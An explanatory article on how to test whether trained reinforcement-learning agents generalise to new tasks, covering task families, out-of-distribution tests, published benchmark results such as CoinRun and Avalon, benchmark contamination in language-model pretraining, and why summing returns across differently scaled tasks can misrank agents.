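# Measuring how trained reinforcement-learning agents generalise to new tasks, and the problems with summing returns

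## Tasks, returns and trained agents

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives numerical rewards that depend on what it does. Over many attempts, a learning procedure adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Generalisation is how well the resulting skill carries over to tasks the program did not train on.

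*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the study of how trained agents generalise as a nascent field. It reports that much research still tests agents in the same environment they were trained in, using benchmarks such as Atari video games and the MuJoCo physics simulator, and that these agents often fail when the environment changes slightly. A proper test of generalisation needs several tasks, each of which yields its own score. To claim that one agent generalises better than another, researchers have to combine these scores, and the way they do so can change which agent ranks higher.

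### One task

The state is the situation at a given moment. In a maze, this is the program's position, and an action is a move north, south, east or west. After each action, the environment supplies a new state and a reward, which is a single number. One run from the entrance to the exit is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives a common choice of reward for mazes: −1 for every time step before the agent escapes. An escape in 16 steps then has a return of −16, and one in 40 steps has −40, so the quickest route has the highest return.

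Researchers often count later rewards for less than earlier ones. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the first action, R₂ the reward for the second, and so on. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze of this sort. Every step earns 0 except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 1, and γ is 0.99. A program that needs 15 to 17 steps collects a return of about 0.84 to 0.86. The discount does real work here. Without it every escape would earn exactly 1, after ten steps or ten thousand, and training would put no pressure on the program to be quick.

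Suppose the shortest route through a maze has 16 steps. An agent that takes it earns −16 under the textbook's reward and about 0.85 under the other, although the walls and the moves are identical. A task is therefore an environment together with one reward function, and changing the reward function makes a new task. Two designers who want the same behaviour may well choose different reward functions.

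A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of choosing each action. Learning changes the policy, but a test requires a fixed one, so for the purpose of a test, an agent is a trained policy that no longer changes. The textbook uses "agent" more broadly, to cover the learner as well as the decision maker.

### Families of tasks

People are more likely to want an agent for a certain kind of maze than for one particular maze. A task family is a set of tasks, such as mazes of one kind, that share a structure and differ in stated parameters. The values of those parameters are a task's context, which for a maze might be the floor plan.

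Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, put this idea into mathematical form. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single task. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. The contextual version adds a set of contexts C and a function that assigns to each context c its own process:

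M(c) = (S, A, pᶜ, rᶜ, π₀ᶜ)

The states and actions are the same throughout the family, but the transition probabilities pᶜ, the rewards rᶜ and the starting distribution π₀ᶜ may all depend on the context c. Hallak et al. had in mind a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. These influence how a visitor responds to a page but do not change during the visit, just as a context stays fixed during an episode.

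Later papers define the context differently. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context sets physical quantities such as gravity or friction, and the reward function never varies. *Before We Adapt* (2026) divides the context into the rules by which the environment responds to the agent and the physical form those rules take, such as geometry and layout. Its preliminary experiment, in the FourRooms environment, changes only the physical form. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting situation and only 20 vary the reward.

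The context may be visible to the agent or hidden from it. According to *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is typically hidden, so the agent has to cope with a new context without an explicit description of it. This can be impossible when the goal is hidden. If two mazes have the same walls but different exits, and the agent's observations don't show where the exit is, no single policy can take the shortest route in both.

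The tasks for training have to come from somewhere, and the training distribution is the probability distribution over contexts that supplies them. For mazes it might give equal probability to every floor plan on a ten-by-ten grid and no probability to anything larger. Given a distribution p over contexts, Kirk and colleagues define the expected return of a policy π over the family as

R(π) = E꜀~ₚ [ R(π, M(c)) ]

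This is the policy's average return over many tasks, each set by a context drawn from p. The basic definition therefore already adds returns from different tasks, weighted by p. This seems harmless enough when the tasks are mazes of similar size with the same kind of reward.

Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, illustrates these terms. Each game is a family, and the context is the random seed from which the software builds a level. Under the standard protocol, an agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels. The 200 are a sample from the distribution over all seeds, which is the training distribution. (Kirk and colleagues also speak of a distribution at training time that is uniform over the 200 seeds, which describes the levels used in training rather than the source they were sampled from.) A level outside the 200 is a held-out task,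 which is new to the agent but still comes from the training distribution. A twenty-by-twenty maze is "out of distribution" for an agent trained on the ten-by-ten mazes above, because their distribution could never have produced it.

### Agents and the algorithms that produce them

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns experience into a policy. Running it twice produces two different agents. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings chosen to a subspecies of rat. Agents differ because training usually starts from random initial values, and because each agent then learns from its own experience, which depends on chance events and its own earlier choices. When Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with the same algorithm in the same simple maze, the best and worst learned at very different rates.

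Differences between training runs can be large enough to mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. It then split the runs into two groups of five and compared their averages. By a standard statistical test, the chance of so large a difference was 0.0016, low enough to suggest that the groups came from different algorithms. Researchers who want to judge an algorithm therefore train many agents with it. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses 30 seeds for every combination of method and environment and reports the median and the spread of the middle half of the results.

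*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) points out that noise in the environment gives the same policy a different return from one episode to the next, and that the usual practice of reporting only the average return hides this spread. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures this variation separately from the variation between training runs. More test episodes give a better estimate of how good one agent is, but they don't show how good the next agent trained with the same algorithm will be.

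*Let's Play Again* (2019) reports that many researchers train a few agents and publish a summary of the agents' scores, and it warns that the selection of seeds can bias the result. If a researcher trains ten agents, picks the one with the highest score and publishes that same score, the result is partly due to luck. It overstates how well the algorithm usually performs, and probably how well the chosen agent performs too.

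Readers can mistake a published table that tests algorithms for one that tests agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a large collection of Atari games as a test of general ability and tested five versions of a learning method on 55 of them. The researchers tuned the settings on five games and kept the other fifty for the final evaluation. But each version trained from scratch on every game for 5,000 episodes, followed by 500 evaluation episodes without learning, and the researchers repeated this procedure 30 times. Each cell of their table therefore averages the scores of 30 agents. One version's scores on all 55 games come from 1,650 agents, each tested on the same game it had trained on.

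DISCO, one of the five versions, did reasonably well on the tuning games and much worse on the rest. The method and its settings failed to generalise, but this doesn't show whether an agent trained on Seaquest could play Zaxxon. Bellemare and colleagues collected the kind of evidence needed to choose a training method for future projects, but someone about to install a particular trained controller needs to know how that controller behaves on new tasks.

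### With and without practice

A tester also has to say whether the agent may practise on the new task. In zero-shot testing, it gets no further training and no trial runs. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) describes this condition as receiving no gradient updates during the test, so the agent's neural network keeps the parameters it learned in training.

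The definition given by Kirk and colleagues still allows an agent to adapt within the single episode on which it is evaluated. An agent with some form of memory can remember that a corridor was a dead end and avoid it for the rest of the episode. Its parameters stay fixed while its behaviour responds to what has happened so far.

The alternative is to give the agent a few practice episodes, or some further training on the new task, before scoring it. The score then reflects the amount of practice as well as the agent's prior training. An agent that starts badly but adapts fast may score lower after one practice episode than an agent that starts better but adapts more slowly, and higher after fifty, so the result means little unless the tester reports how much practice was allowed.

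Kirk and colleagues accept that practice is often possible in reality, but they give two reasons for measuring performance without it. First, an agent that will keep learning after its release must already be reasonably good when released to be safe. Second, where checking an agent is expensive, a fixed agent may need only one check, while one that keeps changing is likely to need another after every update.

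### Three agents and four tasks

The results of such a test fit naturally in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. The numbers below are fictitious. Agents A, B and C are fixed policies that did not train on any of the four tasks, so all the tests are zero-shot. Each entry is the average return over enough episodes to make the effect of chance negligible. Two extra rows show the returns of random play and a competent reference player for comparison.

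| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Reference play | 1000 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent A | 900 | 0.2 | −80 | 2 |
| Agent B | 600 | 0.7 | −30 | 7 |
| Agent C | 700 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Task 1 could be an arcade game that counts points, and Task 2 a maze that gives a reward of 1 for an escape and 0 otherwise, so that an average of 0.2 means one escape in five attempts. Task 3 could be a driving test that only deducts points, and Task 4 a search for ten hidden objects. Scales this different are common. In the Atari results of Bellemare and colleagues, a human beginner averages −2 in Boxing and 6,087 in H.E.R.O.

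Agent A comes close to reference play on Task 1 but is much nearer to random play on the other three. Agent B is well above random play on all four tasks but does not match reference play on any of them. Agent C matches reference play on Tasks 2 and 3 and beats B on Task 1, but does no better than random play on Task 4. In any pair, each agent beats the other on at least one task, so the table alone does not rank the three by how well they generalise.

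## What makes a test task out of distribution, and how test sets are built

Agents A, B and C did not train on any of the four test tasks in the table, but the table does not show how much those tasks differ from their training tasks. Escaping from seven mazes in ten is fairly ordinary for an agent that trained on thousands of similar mazes, but remarkable for one that trained only in empty rooms.

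### Where the training distribution ends

A test task is out of distribution if the training distribution could not produce it, or would do so with only negligible probability. When contexts are separate items, such as floor plans, a context c is out of distribution if p(c) = 0, where p is the training distribution. This condition doesn't work for continuous parameters such as friction, because any exact value has probability zero, including the values that occurred in training. For these, c is out of distribution if training never takes a value from some interval around c.

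The second half, about negligible probability, makes sense only for kinds of task, not individual tasks. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 places where a wall could separate two neighbouring cells. If the generator tosses a fair coin for each, every floor plan has a probability of 2⁻¹⁸⁰, so every maze would literally count as out of distribution, even those the agent trained on. But the generator often produces mazes with 90 walls and practically never produces one with fewer than 30. Since any maze can be described in a way that places it in some rare kind, testers should name the kind before they see the results.

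A new maze from the generator that made the training mazes is still in distribution, like the held-out levels in Procgen. Classifying a maze this way requires a generator. If a person drew the ten training mazes by hand, there is no defined probability of drawing any particular eleventh maze, so testers can only describe how it differs from the ten.

Suppose the training mazes are either small with moving obstacles or large without them. A large maze with moving obstacles is out of distribution because the training distribution includes each of these features but never both together.

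A test task is most plainly out of distribution when one of its parameters falls outside the training range, though this doesn't necessarily make the task harder. For the agent trained on ten-by-ten mazes, a three-by-three maze is as much out of distribution as the twenty-by-twenty one. Kirk and colleagues point out that a test set can be easier than the training set, in which case an unchanged score does not imply perfect generalisation.

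Whether a task with a new goal is out of distribution depends on whether, and how, goals varied in training. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box whose position changed with the random seed. A new position from the same range is in distribution for that agent. If the box had always been on the left in training, a box on the right would be out of distribution. Zhang et al. call generalisation to new seeds of one simulator "within-task" and generalisation to other settings of the simulator "out-of-task". "Out-of-task" is broader than "out of distribution" because it also covers new settings from the same range as those used in training.

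A test task can also differ from training only in its reward rule. For example, the maze and its exit might stay the same, but the agent might now earn reward for stepping on red tiles instead of for escaping. In a zero-shot test, the agent does not learn from rewards and usually cannot observe them, so it behaves exactly as before and only its score changes. A low score then shows that the two rules favour different behaviour, not that the agent failed to respond to the change, which it could not observe. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in the first version of *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when rewards vary, a policy often needs some indication of the goal. An instruction such as "step on the red tiles" would provide one, and testers could then check whether training included that instruction.

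### Interpolation, combination and extrapolation

Testers who control the parameters can classify test tasks more finely than as in or out of distribution. Kirk and colleagues classify them by where their parameters lie relative to those in training. In their example, every training task has either friction or gravity set to 1 and the other set between 0.5 and 1, so the two are never both below 1.

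| Friction | Gravity | Type of test | Out of distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation | No |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Combinatorial interpolation | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation | Yes |

In combinatorial interpolation, each value is familiar from training but the combination is new. The survey formally defines these tasks as those inside the convex hull of the training tasks, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In this example, the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. That excludes one of the survey's own examples, the task with friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9. The informal description, familiar values in a new combination, covers the whole square in which both values lie between 0.5 and 1, and is the better guide.

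A test task can be out of distribution even if it interpolates between training tasks. If friction in training takes values from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.8 to 1, a test at 0.6 lies between training values, but the agent could not have encountered it in training.

Some factors, such as colour schemes or types of enemy, have no natural order, so no value lies between two others. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be the easiest test, followed by new combinations that involve unordered factors, then extrapolation along an ordered factor, and finally a new value of an unordered one. They also expect a test to be harder when more factors are outside their training range, and easier when training covered a wide range. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to produce correct behaviour on entirely unseen values, which would require something extra,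 such as prior knowledge or the ability to adapt during the test.

### New levels of the same game

The best-known early study tested agents within the training distribution. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game called CoinRun at OpenAI. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. A later experiment on misdirected goals exploited the coin's consistent position. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin gives the only reward. A program generates each level from one of more than four billion random seeds.

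The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million time steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so the agent with 100 levels must have played each one about 25,000 times. The researchers then tested the agents zero-shot on held-out levels and averaged each result over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the procedure five times with new training levels, and then did the same with a larger neural network. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the scores below amount to the percentage of levels completed.

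| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Large network, training | Large network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network does best on its training levels when it is trained on 100 of them, where it is nearly perfect, but it fails a third of the time on new levels. Ranking the agents by their performance on training levels would almost reverse their ranking on new levels.

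The number of training levels needed depends on the task. In a maze game from the same study, the large network with added memory completed 99% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the difference disappeared with around 128,000 training mazes. Zhang and colleagues found that about ten training seeds were enough for a simulated two-link pendulum. Five were enough for their throwing task, but 100 were too few when they added four more boxes and told the agent which one to hit.

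*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a successor to CoinRun and the suite of sixteen games described earlier. In one experiment, the researchers trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order at test time, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about levels in general.

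### What a random seed hides

A CoinRun score of 70 does not show which levels the agent fails. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. To train an agent on difficulties 1 and 2 and test it on 3, a tester would need to be able to set these values rather than only pick a seed.

Kirk and colleagues' main argument against relying only on procedurally generated levels is that, if the seed is the only input, the only real choice is how many levels to train on, and the only meaningful test is on the full range of levels. Such a test measures generalisation overall. To find out whether an agent copes with more enemies or longer levels, researchers would have to label the generated levels one by one or take the generator apart. It is also hard to verify that a combination of features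 is new.

They would keep generators, which are often the only practical source of varied layouts. They recommend environments in which a program fills in the details while researchers control the factors of interest. One of their examples is Obstacle Tower, a 3D game with generated floor layouts and adjustable visual features.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated levels and tested them on levels designed by people. Success on the human-designed levels seemed to depend heavily on the design of the generator. A high score on new levels from one generator may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent will do on levels from other sources.

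### Small gaps and weak agents

The generalisation gap is an agent's score on training tasks minus its score on test tasks:

gap(π) = R(π, training tasks) − R(π, test tasks)

For the small CoinRun network with 100 training levels, the gap between training and test performance is 99.5 − 66.8 = 32.7 points. A large gap between training and test levels from the same generator is good evidence that the agent has learned peculiarities of its training levels, but a small gap is much harder to interpret.

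In Task 4 of the table, agent B finds seven of the ten hidden objects on average and agent C finds none. If B found nine on training tasks of the same kind and C again found none, B would have a gap of 2 between training and test, and C a gap of 0. Ranking by the gap would then put C first, although C can't search at all. A program that presses buttons at random has no gap either, because its choices don't depend on whether a level is new.

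The problem also affects agents that are merely weaker. The small CoinRun network trained on 16,000 levels has a gap of 1.7 points and completes 88% of new levels. The large network trained on 4,000 levels has a similar gap of 1.8 points but completes 96%. Cobbe and colleagues report that some Procgen games show a relatively small gap only because both training and test scores are poor.

The gap between training and test scores can also shrink because training scores fall. When the number of training levels rose from 100 to 8,000, the small CoinRun network's gap fell by 27.7 points. Higher test scores account for 17.2 of those points, and lower training scores for the other 10.5.

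Kirk and colleagues see some merit in measuring the gap between training and test performance, because benchmark tasks often differ greatly from the tasks people care about and because training performance is so sensitive to tuning. They still recommend comparing overall test performance on specific kinds of problem. In the later version of their survey, they call the gap a useful addition to test performance but not a replacement for it. Reporting both training and test scores avoids having to choose between the two measures, since readers can calculate the gap themselves.

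### Default, random and extreme physics

In CoinRun, the training and test levels come from the same generator. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested agents both inside and outside the training distribution by varying the physics of six simulated control problems. These included balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot walk.

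Each problem has three versions. In the default version (D), all physical parameters keep their standard values. In the random version (R), each parameter varies within a range around its standard value. In the extreme version (E), each takes a value just above or just below that range. The pendulum's length, for instance, is 1 in D, between 0.75 and 1.25 in R, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in E. Its mass varies over the same ranges. Because every parameter in E is extreme at once, a pendulum of extreme length and ordinary mass never appears, and researchers can't tell which parameter caused a poor result.

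Packer and colleagues counted successes instead of adding up rewards. A walking robot, for example, succeeded if it covered 20 metres. One reason was that a heavier torso changes how much energy a robot uses, and therefore its reward, even when it walks just as far.

Training on each of the three versions and testing on each gives nine success rates. Writing the training version first, Packer and colleagues reduce them to three figures:

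- default = DD
- interpolation = RR
- extrapolation = ∛(DR × DE × RE)

The third is a geometric mean, which a single poor result lowers sharply. Success rates of 90, 60 and 0 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 0. Different patterns can also give the same figure. Rates of 80, 20 and 30 have a geometric mean of about 36, and so do rates of 40, 40 and 30, although the first method does much better on small changes to the default and the second on large ones.

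The extrapolation figure also describes a learning algorithm rather than any single agent, because DR and DE come from agents trained on the default version and RE comes from agents trained on the random one.

A standard algorithm called PPO scored 78 on default, 71 on interpolation and 48 on extrapolation, averaged over the six problems. Scores varied widely between problems. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO fell from 86 on default to 40 on interpolation and 10 on extrapolation, while another standard algorithm, A2C, scored 100 on interpolation and 94 on extrapolation when balancing the pole. Part of the decline is by design, because the researchers chose the ranges by hand so that agents trained on the default version would struggle in R and fail in E. The comparison between algorithms is more informative. A2C averaged 64 on extrapolation, and none of the methods designed specifically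 for generalisation did better.

One of those methods, RL²-PPO, a version of PPO meant to adapt to its surroundings, scored 22 on default and 21 on extrapolation. Its score barely fell under unfamiliar physics because it had hardly learned the tasks under the default physics.

### One visual change at a time

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) changes a single known factor per test. Its platform game has 93 adjustable parameters, and the benchmark consists of 34 pairs of training and test settings. Within each pair, the physics and rewards are identical and only one aspect of the picture differs.

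The reason for this design is a simple mathematical fact about agents that react only to the current image. Let s be the actual situation in the game, o the image on the screen, and ξ the visual settings. The probability that policy π takes action a in situation s is then

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

where O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that the situation produces that image. If the visual settings change, the agent behaves as though someone had replaced it with a different policy in an unchanged game. Any difference in return comes from the different actions that the new images trigger, because nothing else in the game has changed.

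Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents with ten random seeds per pair. The table gives the average success rate for each group of pairs, where success means covering nearly the whole course.

| What changes | Pairs | Success, training picture | Success, test picture | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% |
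| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% |

Results within a group can differ as much as results between groups. Success fell by 99% when an agent trained on a black background was tested on random noise, but it did not fall at all when an agent trained with three background pictures was tested on a fourth. Both tests use an unseen value of a factor with no natural order, which Kirk and colleagues rank as the hardest category. Their ordering may hold on average, but it is a poor guide to individual tests. The group averages also depend on which pairs the benchmark includes, and Cherepanov and colleagues chose those pairs after a trial run with the same type of agent. They warn against treating the 34 pairs as a universal ranking of difficulty.

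A policy that ignores the picture and always moves right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time, though its return is very low because jumping is penalised. Under altered filters or lighting, the trained agents succeed much less often than this policy, as the unfamiliar picture seems to trigger actions that get in the way. Under altered filters, they cover only 12% less distance than before, so someone who looked only at distance would see a minor problem.

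The figures are also optimistic, because Cherepanov and colleagues evaluated each agent repeatedly during training and recorded its highest value on each measure. The best results on the training picture and the test picture may therefore come from different points in training, and so from different policies. They chose this method to find the best transfer that an algorithm could achieve. A user would have to choose one version of the agent, and could not identify the best one without results under the new conditions.

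### Familiar skills in new sequences

A test can also vary what the agent has to accomplish. Avalon (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) is a 3D survival game with twenty tasks that share the same controls, physics and reward. The agent gains energy by eating and loses it through falls and predator attacks. The tasks differ only in what stands between the agent and its food. Sixteen basic tasks have at most one obstacle, such as a cliff to climb or a chasm to bridge. The other four are compositional, meaning that a world may require several basic skills, often in sequence.

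In one of the standard settings, agents train on the sixteen basic tasks and are then tested on those and the four compositional tasks. The test worlds for the basic tasks are new but come from the generators used in training, while the compositional worlds are out of distribution. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the average human scores 1, the strongest agent averaged 0.27 on the basic tasks and 0.04 on the compositional ones.

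This drop is probably due more to the difficulty of the compositional tasks than to the novelty of the combinations. Agents that trained on all twenty tasks did no better on the compositional ones than agents that had never seen them. The agents were also weak at the basic skills, scoring about 0.1 for stacking and bridging and zero for throwing. Any score on out-of-distribution tasks depends on both novelty and difficulty, so researchers need a comparison agent that trained on the test tasks to separate the two.

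Success on a task also doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned the skill the task is named after. Albrecht and colleagues saw agents open doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, instead of lifting it by hand. This worked reliably in Avalon, but it might not work with a different door.

### Choices in building a test set

When test tasks are sampled from a generator, the average score estimates how well the agent does over everything the generator can produce, but the sample may miss rare, important cases. Handwritten tasks can cover these cases, but their average score depends on the writer's choices and does not estimate performance over any wider population. Avalon's fixed test set is a compromise. It has 50 generated worlds per task, a fifth of them normally at maximum difficulty, and the set for the eating task includes every type of food. Each task's average score is therefore taken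 over a deliberately balanced set rather than a random sample.

Generators sometimes produce tasks that nobody can solve. If 1% of the tasks in a test set are unsolvable, no agent can succeed on more than 99%. This doesn't affect the ranking if every agent scores the same on the unsolvable tasks. But the ranking can change if agents lose points for each action, because an agent that gives up at once scores higher on those tasks than one that keeps trying. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, but they do not guarantee it.

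Impossible tasks are hard to tell from difficult ones. In the Avalon study, human volunteers at first failed to complete 26 of the 1,000 test worlds for reasons other than software bugs. More players then tried these worlds and completed 20 of them. The researchers replaced the remaining six, although they judged only one to be impossible, because its jagged terrain put the fruit out of reach. Replacing the other five made the test slightly easier, so human failure is a risky criterion for discarding tasks, especially when the agents under test may be better than people.

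The number of test tasks determines how precise the score is. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n independently sampled tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 tasks and a success rate of one half, this is about 7 percentage points. With the 10,000 episodes of the CoinRun study and a success rate of 88%, it is about a third of a point. Near-copies of a task aren't independent, so they add less information than their number suggests. Adding more tasks of one kind also can't make up for missing kinds. For example, KAGE-Bench tests only one change in layout colour, from cyan to red. Running ten training seeds measures the effect of this change quite well, but can't show how agents would respond to green.

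Repeatedly using a test set to choose between versions of an agent inflates results in the same way as publishing only the best of several training runs. If a developer compares 20 equally good versions on 50 tasks, with independent errors and a standard error of 7 points each, the highest score will be about 13 points too high on average. The usual remedy is to choose between versions on separate validation tasks and run the final test once. Testing on newly generated levels also removes the effect of luck with particular levels, but a developer can still gradually adapt a method to the generator.

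If the validation tasks for an out-of-distribution test include extreme physics, developers can choose settings that suit those conditions, even if the agent never trained on them. Packer and colleagues avoided this by choosing each agent's settings according to its results on the version of the environment it trained on. Their extrapolation scores are therefore a fairer estimate of how agents perform when nobody knows in advance how conditions will change.

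### What "unseen" means for a language model

All these protocols rely on testers knowing what an agent trained on, which they usually don't for agents built on language models. Developers first pretrain such a model, which means training it to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. They may then train it further by reinforcement learning. A test task that is absent from the reinforcement-learning stage may still appear in some form in the pretraining text.

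Public benchmarks are especially likely to appear in a model's pretraining data. The code for Procgen and Avalon is freely available. Albrecht and colleagues also published the recorded movements of human players on all 1,000 of Avalon's test worlds, and their paper prints the seeds of 30 worlds that caused trouble. A model whose pretraining text included such material could have learned the rules of a game, the program that generates its levels, or the solution to a particular level. Knowing the rules seems fair, since Avalon's human players also received basic instructions and two practice levels per task. But an agent that remembers a solution may succeed without the skill that the test is supposed to measure.

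The definition of "out of distribution" does not settle how to classify a task that is described in the pretraining text, because it requires a probability distribution over tasks and a collection of text does not supply one. A model that has read a walkthrough of a maze, for example, has not been in the maze or received a reward for escaping from it. It is more accurate to report that the task was held out of the reinforcement-learning stage, and to add whether it appears in the pretraining text, or that this is unknown if the developer has not searched the text.

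Testers can check whether an agent is remembering solutions by comparing its scores on published levels with its scores on new levels of the same difficulty from the same generator. Clearly higher scores on the published levels suggest that the agent has seen them before. Equal scores do not rule out knowledge of the rules or the generator, which would help equally on both sets. Changing a rule would make some of that knowledge useless, but it may also make the game harder for everyone, so testers would need to measure how much the change affects people or agents without such knowledge.

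Kirk and colleagues argue that agents are unlikely to extrapolate well without some prior knowledge, and pretraining is one way to provide it. But this knowledge makes test scores misleading when the pretraining text covers the test tasks much better than the tasks the agent will meet in use. An agent may do well in a famous game that thousands of web pages describe and then fail in a company's internal software, which no public page mentions.

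## Why returns from different tasks cannot simply be added

The simplest way to give agents A, B and C one score each is to add up their returns in the table. A gets 900 + 0.2 − 80 + 2 = 822.2, C gets 701 and B gets 577.7. A comes first even though it is close to random play on three of the four tasks. The agents differ by up to 300 points on Task 1, but by at most 80 on Task 3, 7 on Task 4 and 0.8 on Task 2, so Task 1 largely decides the order.

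### The rescaling argument

Someone might reply that the arcade game in Task 1 deserves to count for most. The trouble is that its influence comes from a convention about how many points to award. As an argument:

1. Multiplying all the rewards of a task by the same positive number does not change which policy is best at it.
2. A measure of generalisation should not rank agents differently when nothing about the tasks or the agents' behaviour has changed.
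3. Such a multiplication can change which agent has the highest sum of returns.
4. The sum of returns is therefore not a measure of generalisation.

The first premise follows from the definition of a return. If every reward is k times as large, so is the return of every episode, and the expected return of each policy π becomes k·J(π), where J(π) was its expected return before. The order of all policies stays the same, not just the best one. The agents in the table are also fixed, so they act exactly as before. (Rescaling the rewards during training is a different matter, because many learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards and might produce a different agent.)

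The table confirms the third premise. If the designer of Task 4 had awarded 100 points for each hidden object instead of one, the sums would be 1270.7 for B, 1020.2 for A and 701 for C. B would move from last place to first, although each agent would have found the same objects as before. If the designer of Task 3 had instead made every deduction ten times as large, C would lead with 701, ahead of B with 307.7 and A with 102.2. An agent that is better than all the others on some task will come first if the multiplier for that task is large enough. Each of the three agents is best at some task, so the sum can put any of them first. Averaging doesn't help, because it only divides every total by four.

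The Atari results of Bellemare and colleagues show the same effect with real scores. Two of their learning methods, Basic and BASS, differ in how they encode the screen. BASS is significantly better on 32 games and significantly worse on 18. Yet Basic's total raw score over all 55 games is about 40,000 points higher. Atlantis, where scores run into the tens of thousands, accounts for 37,312 of those points.

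More elaborate ways of combining raw scores can have the same problem. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) considers Nash averaging, which weights tasks by the equilibrium of a game where one player picks agents and the other picks the tasks hardest for them. On the raw scores of eight algorithms in 54 Atari games, Nash averaging would put all its weight on Skiing, where every algorithm scores below −10,000. In the 2012 results of Bellemare and colleagues, no method scores below −1.1 on Skiing. A difference that large probably comes from how the software converts the game into rewards, rather than from worse play.

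### When rewards share a unit

The second premise is the most open to dispute, because the size of a reward sometimes means something. Suppose the four returns were profits in euros from four warehouses. Multiplying one warehouse's rewards by 100 would then mean that it earns 100 times as much money, so the task would have changed. If an accountant had only switched that warehouse's figures to cents, they could be converted back to euros. It is right to add the returns in this case because they share a meaningful unit, and the same holds when every reward counts lives saved.

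For the sum to be meaningful, one unit of reward must have the same value to the evaluator on every task. A company can usually treat a euro from one warehouse like a euro from another, but a charity that helps four households might value a euro more when it goes to one that is much poorer than the rest. The rewards must also include everything of value. If an agent earns €900 but damages stock worth €500, and the reward ignores the damage, the total is in euros but overstates the profit by €500. Finally, the test must contain each kind of task about as often as it will occur in use, or the evaluator must correct for the difference.

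Boxing and Atlantis are both scored in points, but there is no way to convert one game's points into the other's. Even if the tasks share a unit, as in a family of mazes that all give −1 per step, the sum reflects the total time spent in mazes, so large mazes count for more than small ones. This suits an evaluator who pays for the agent's time, but not one who wants to know whether the agent finds efficient routes in mazes of every size.

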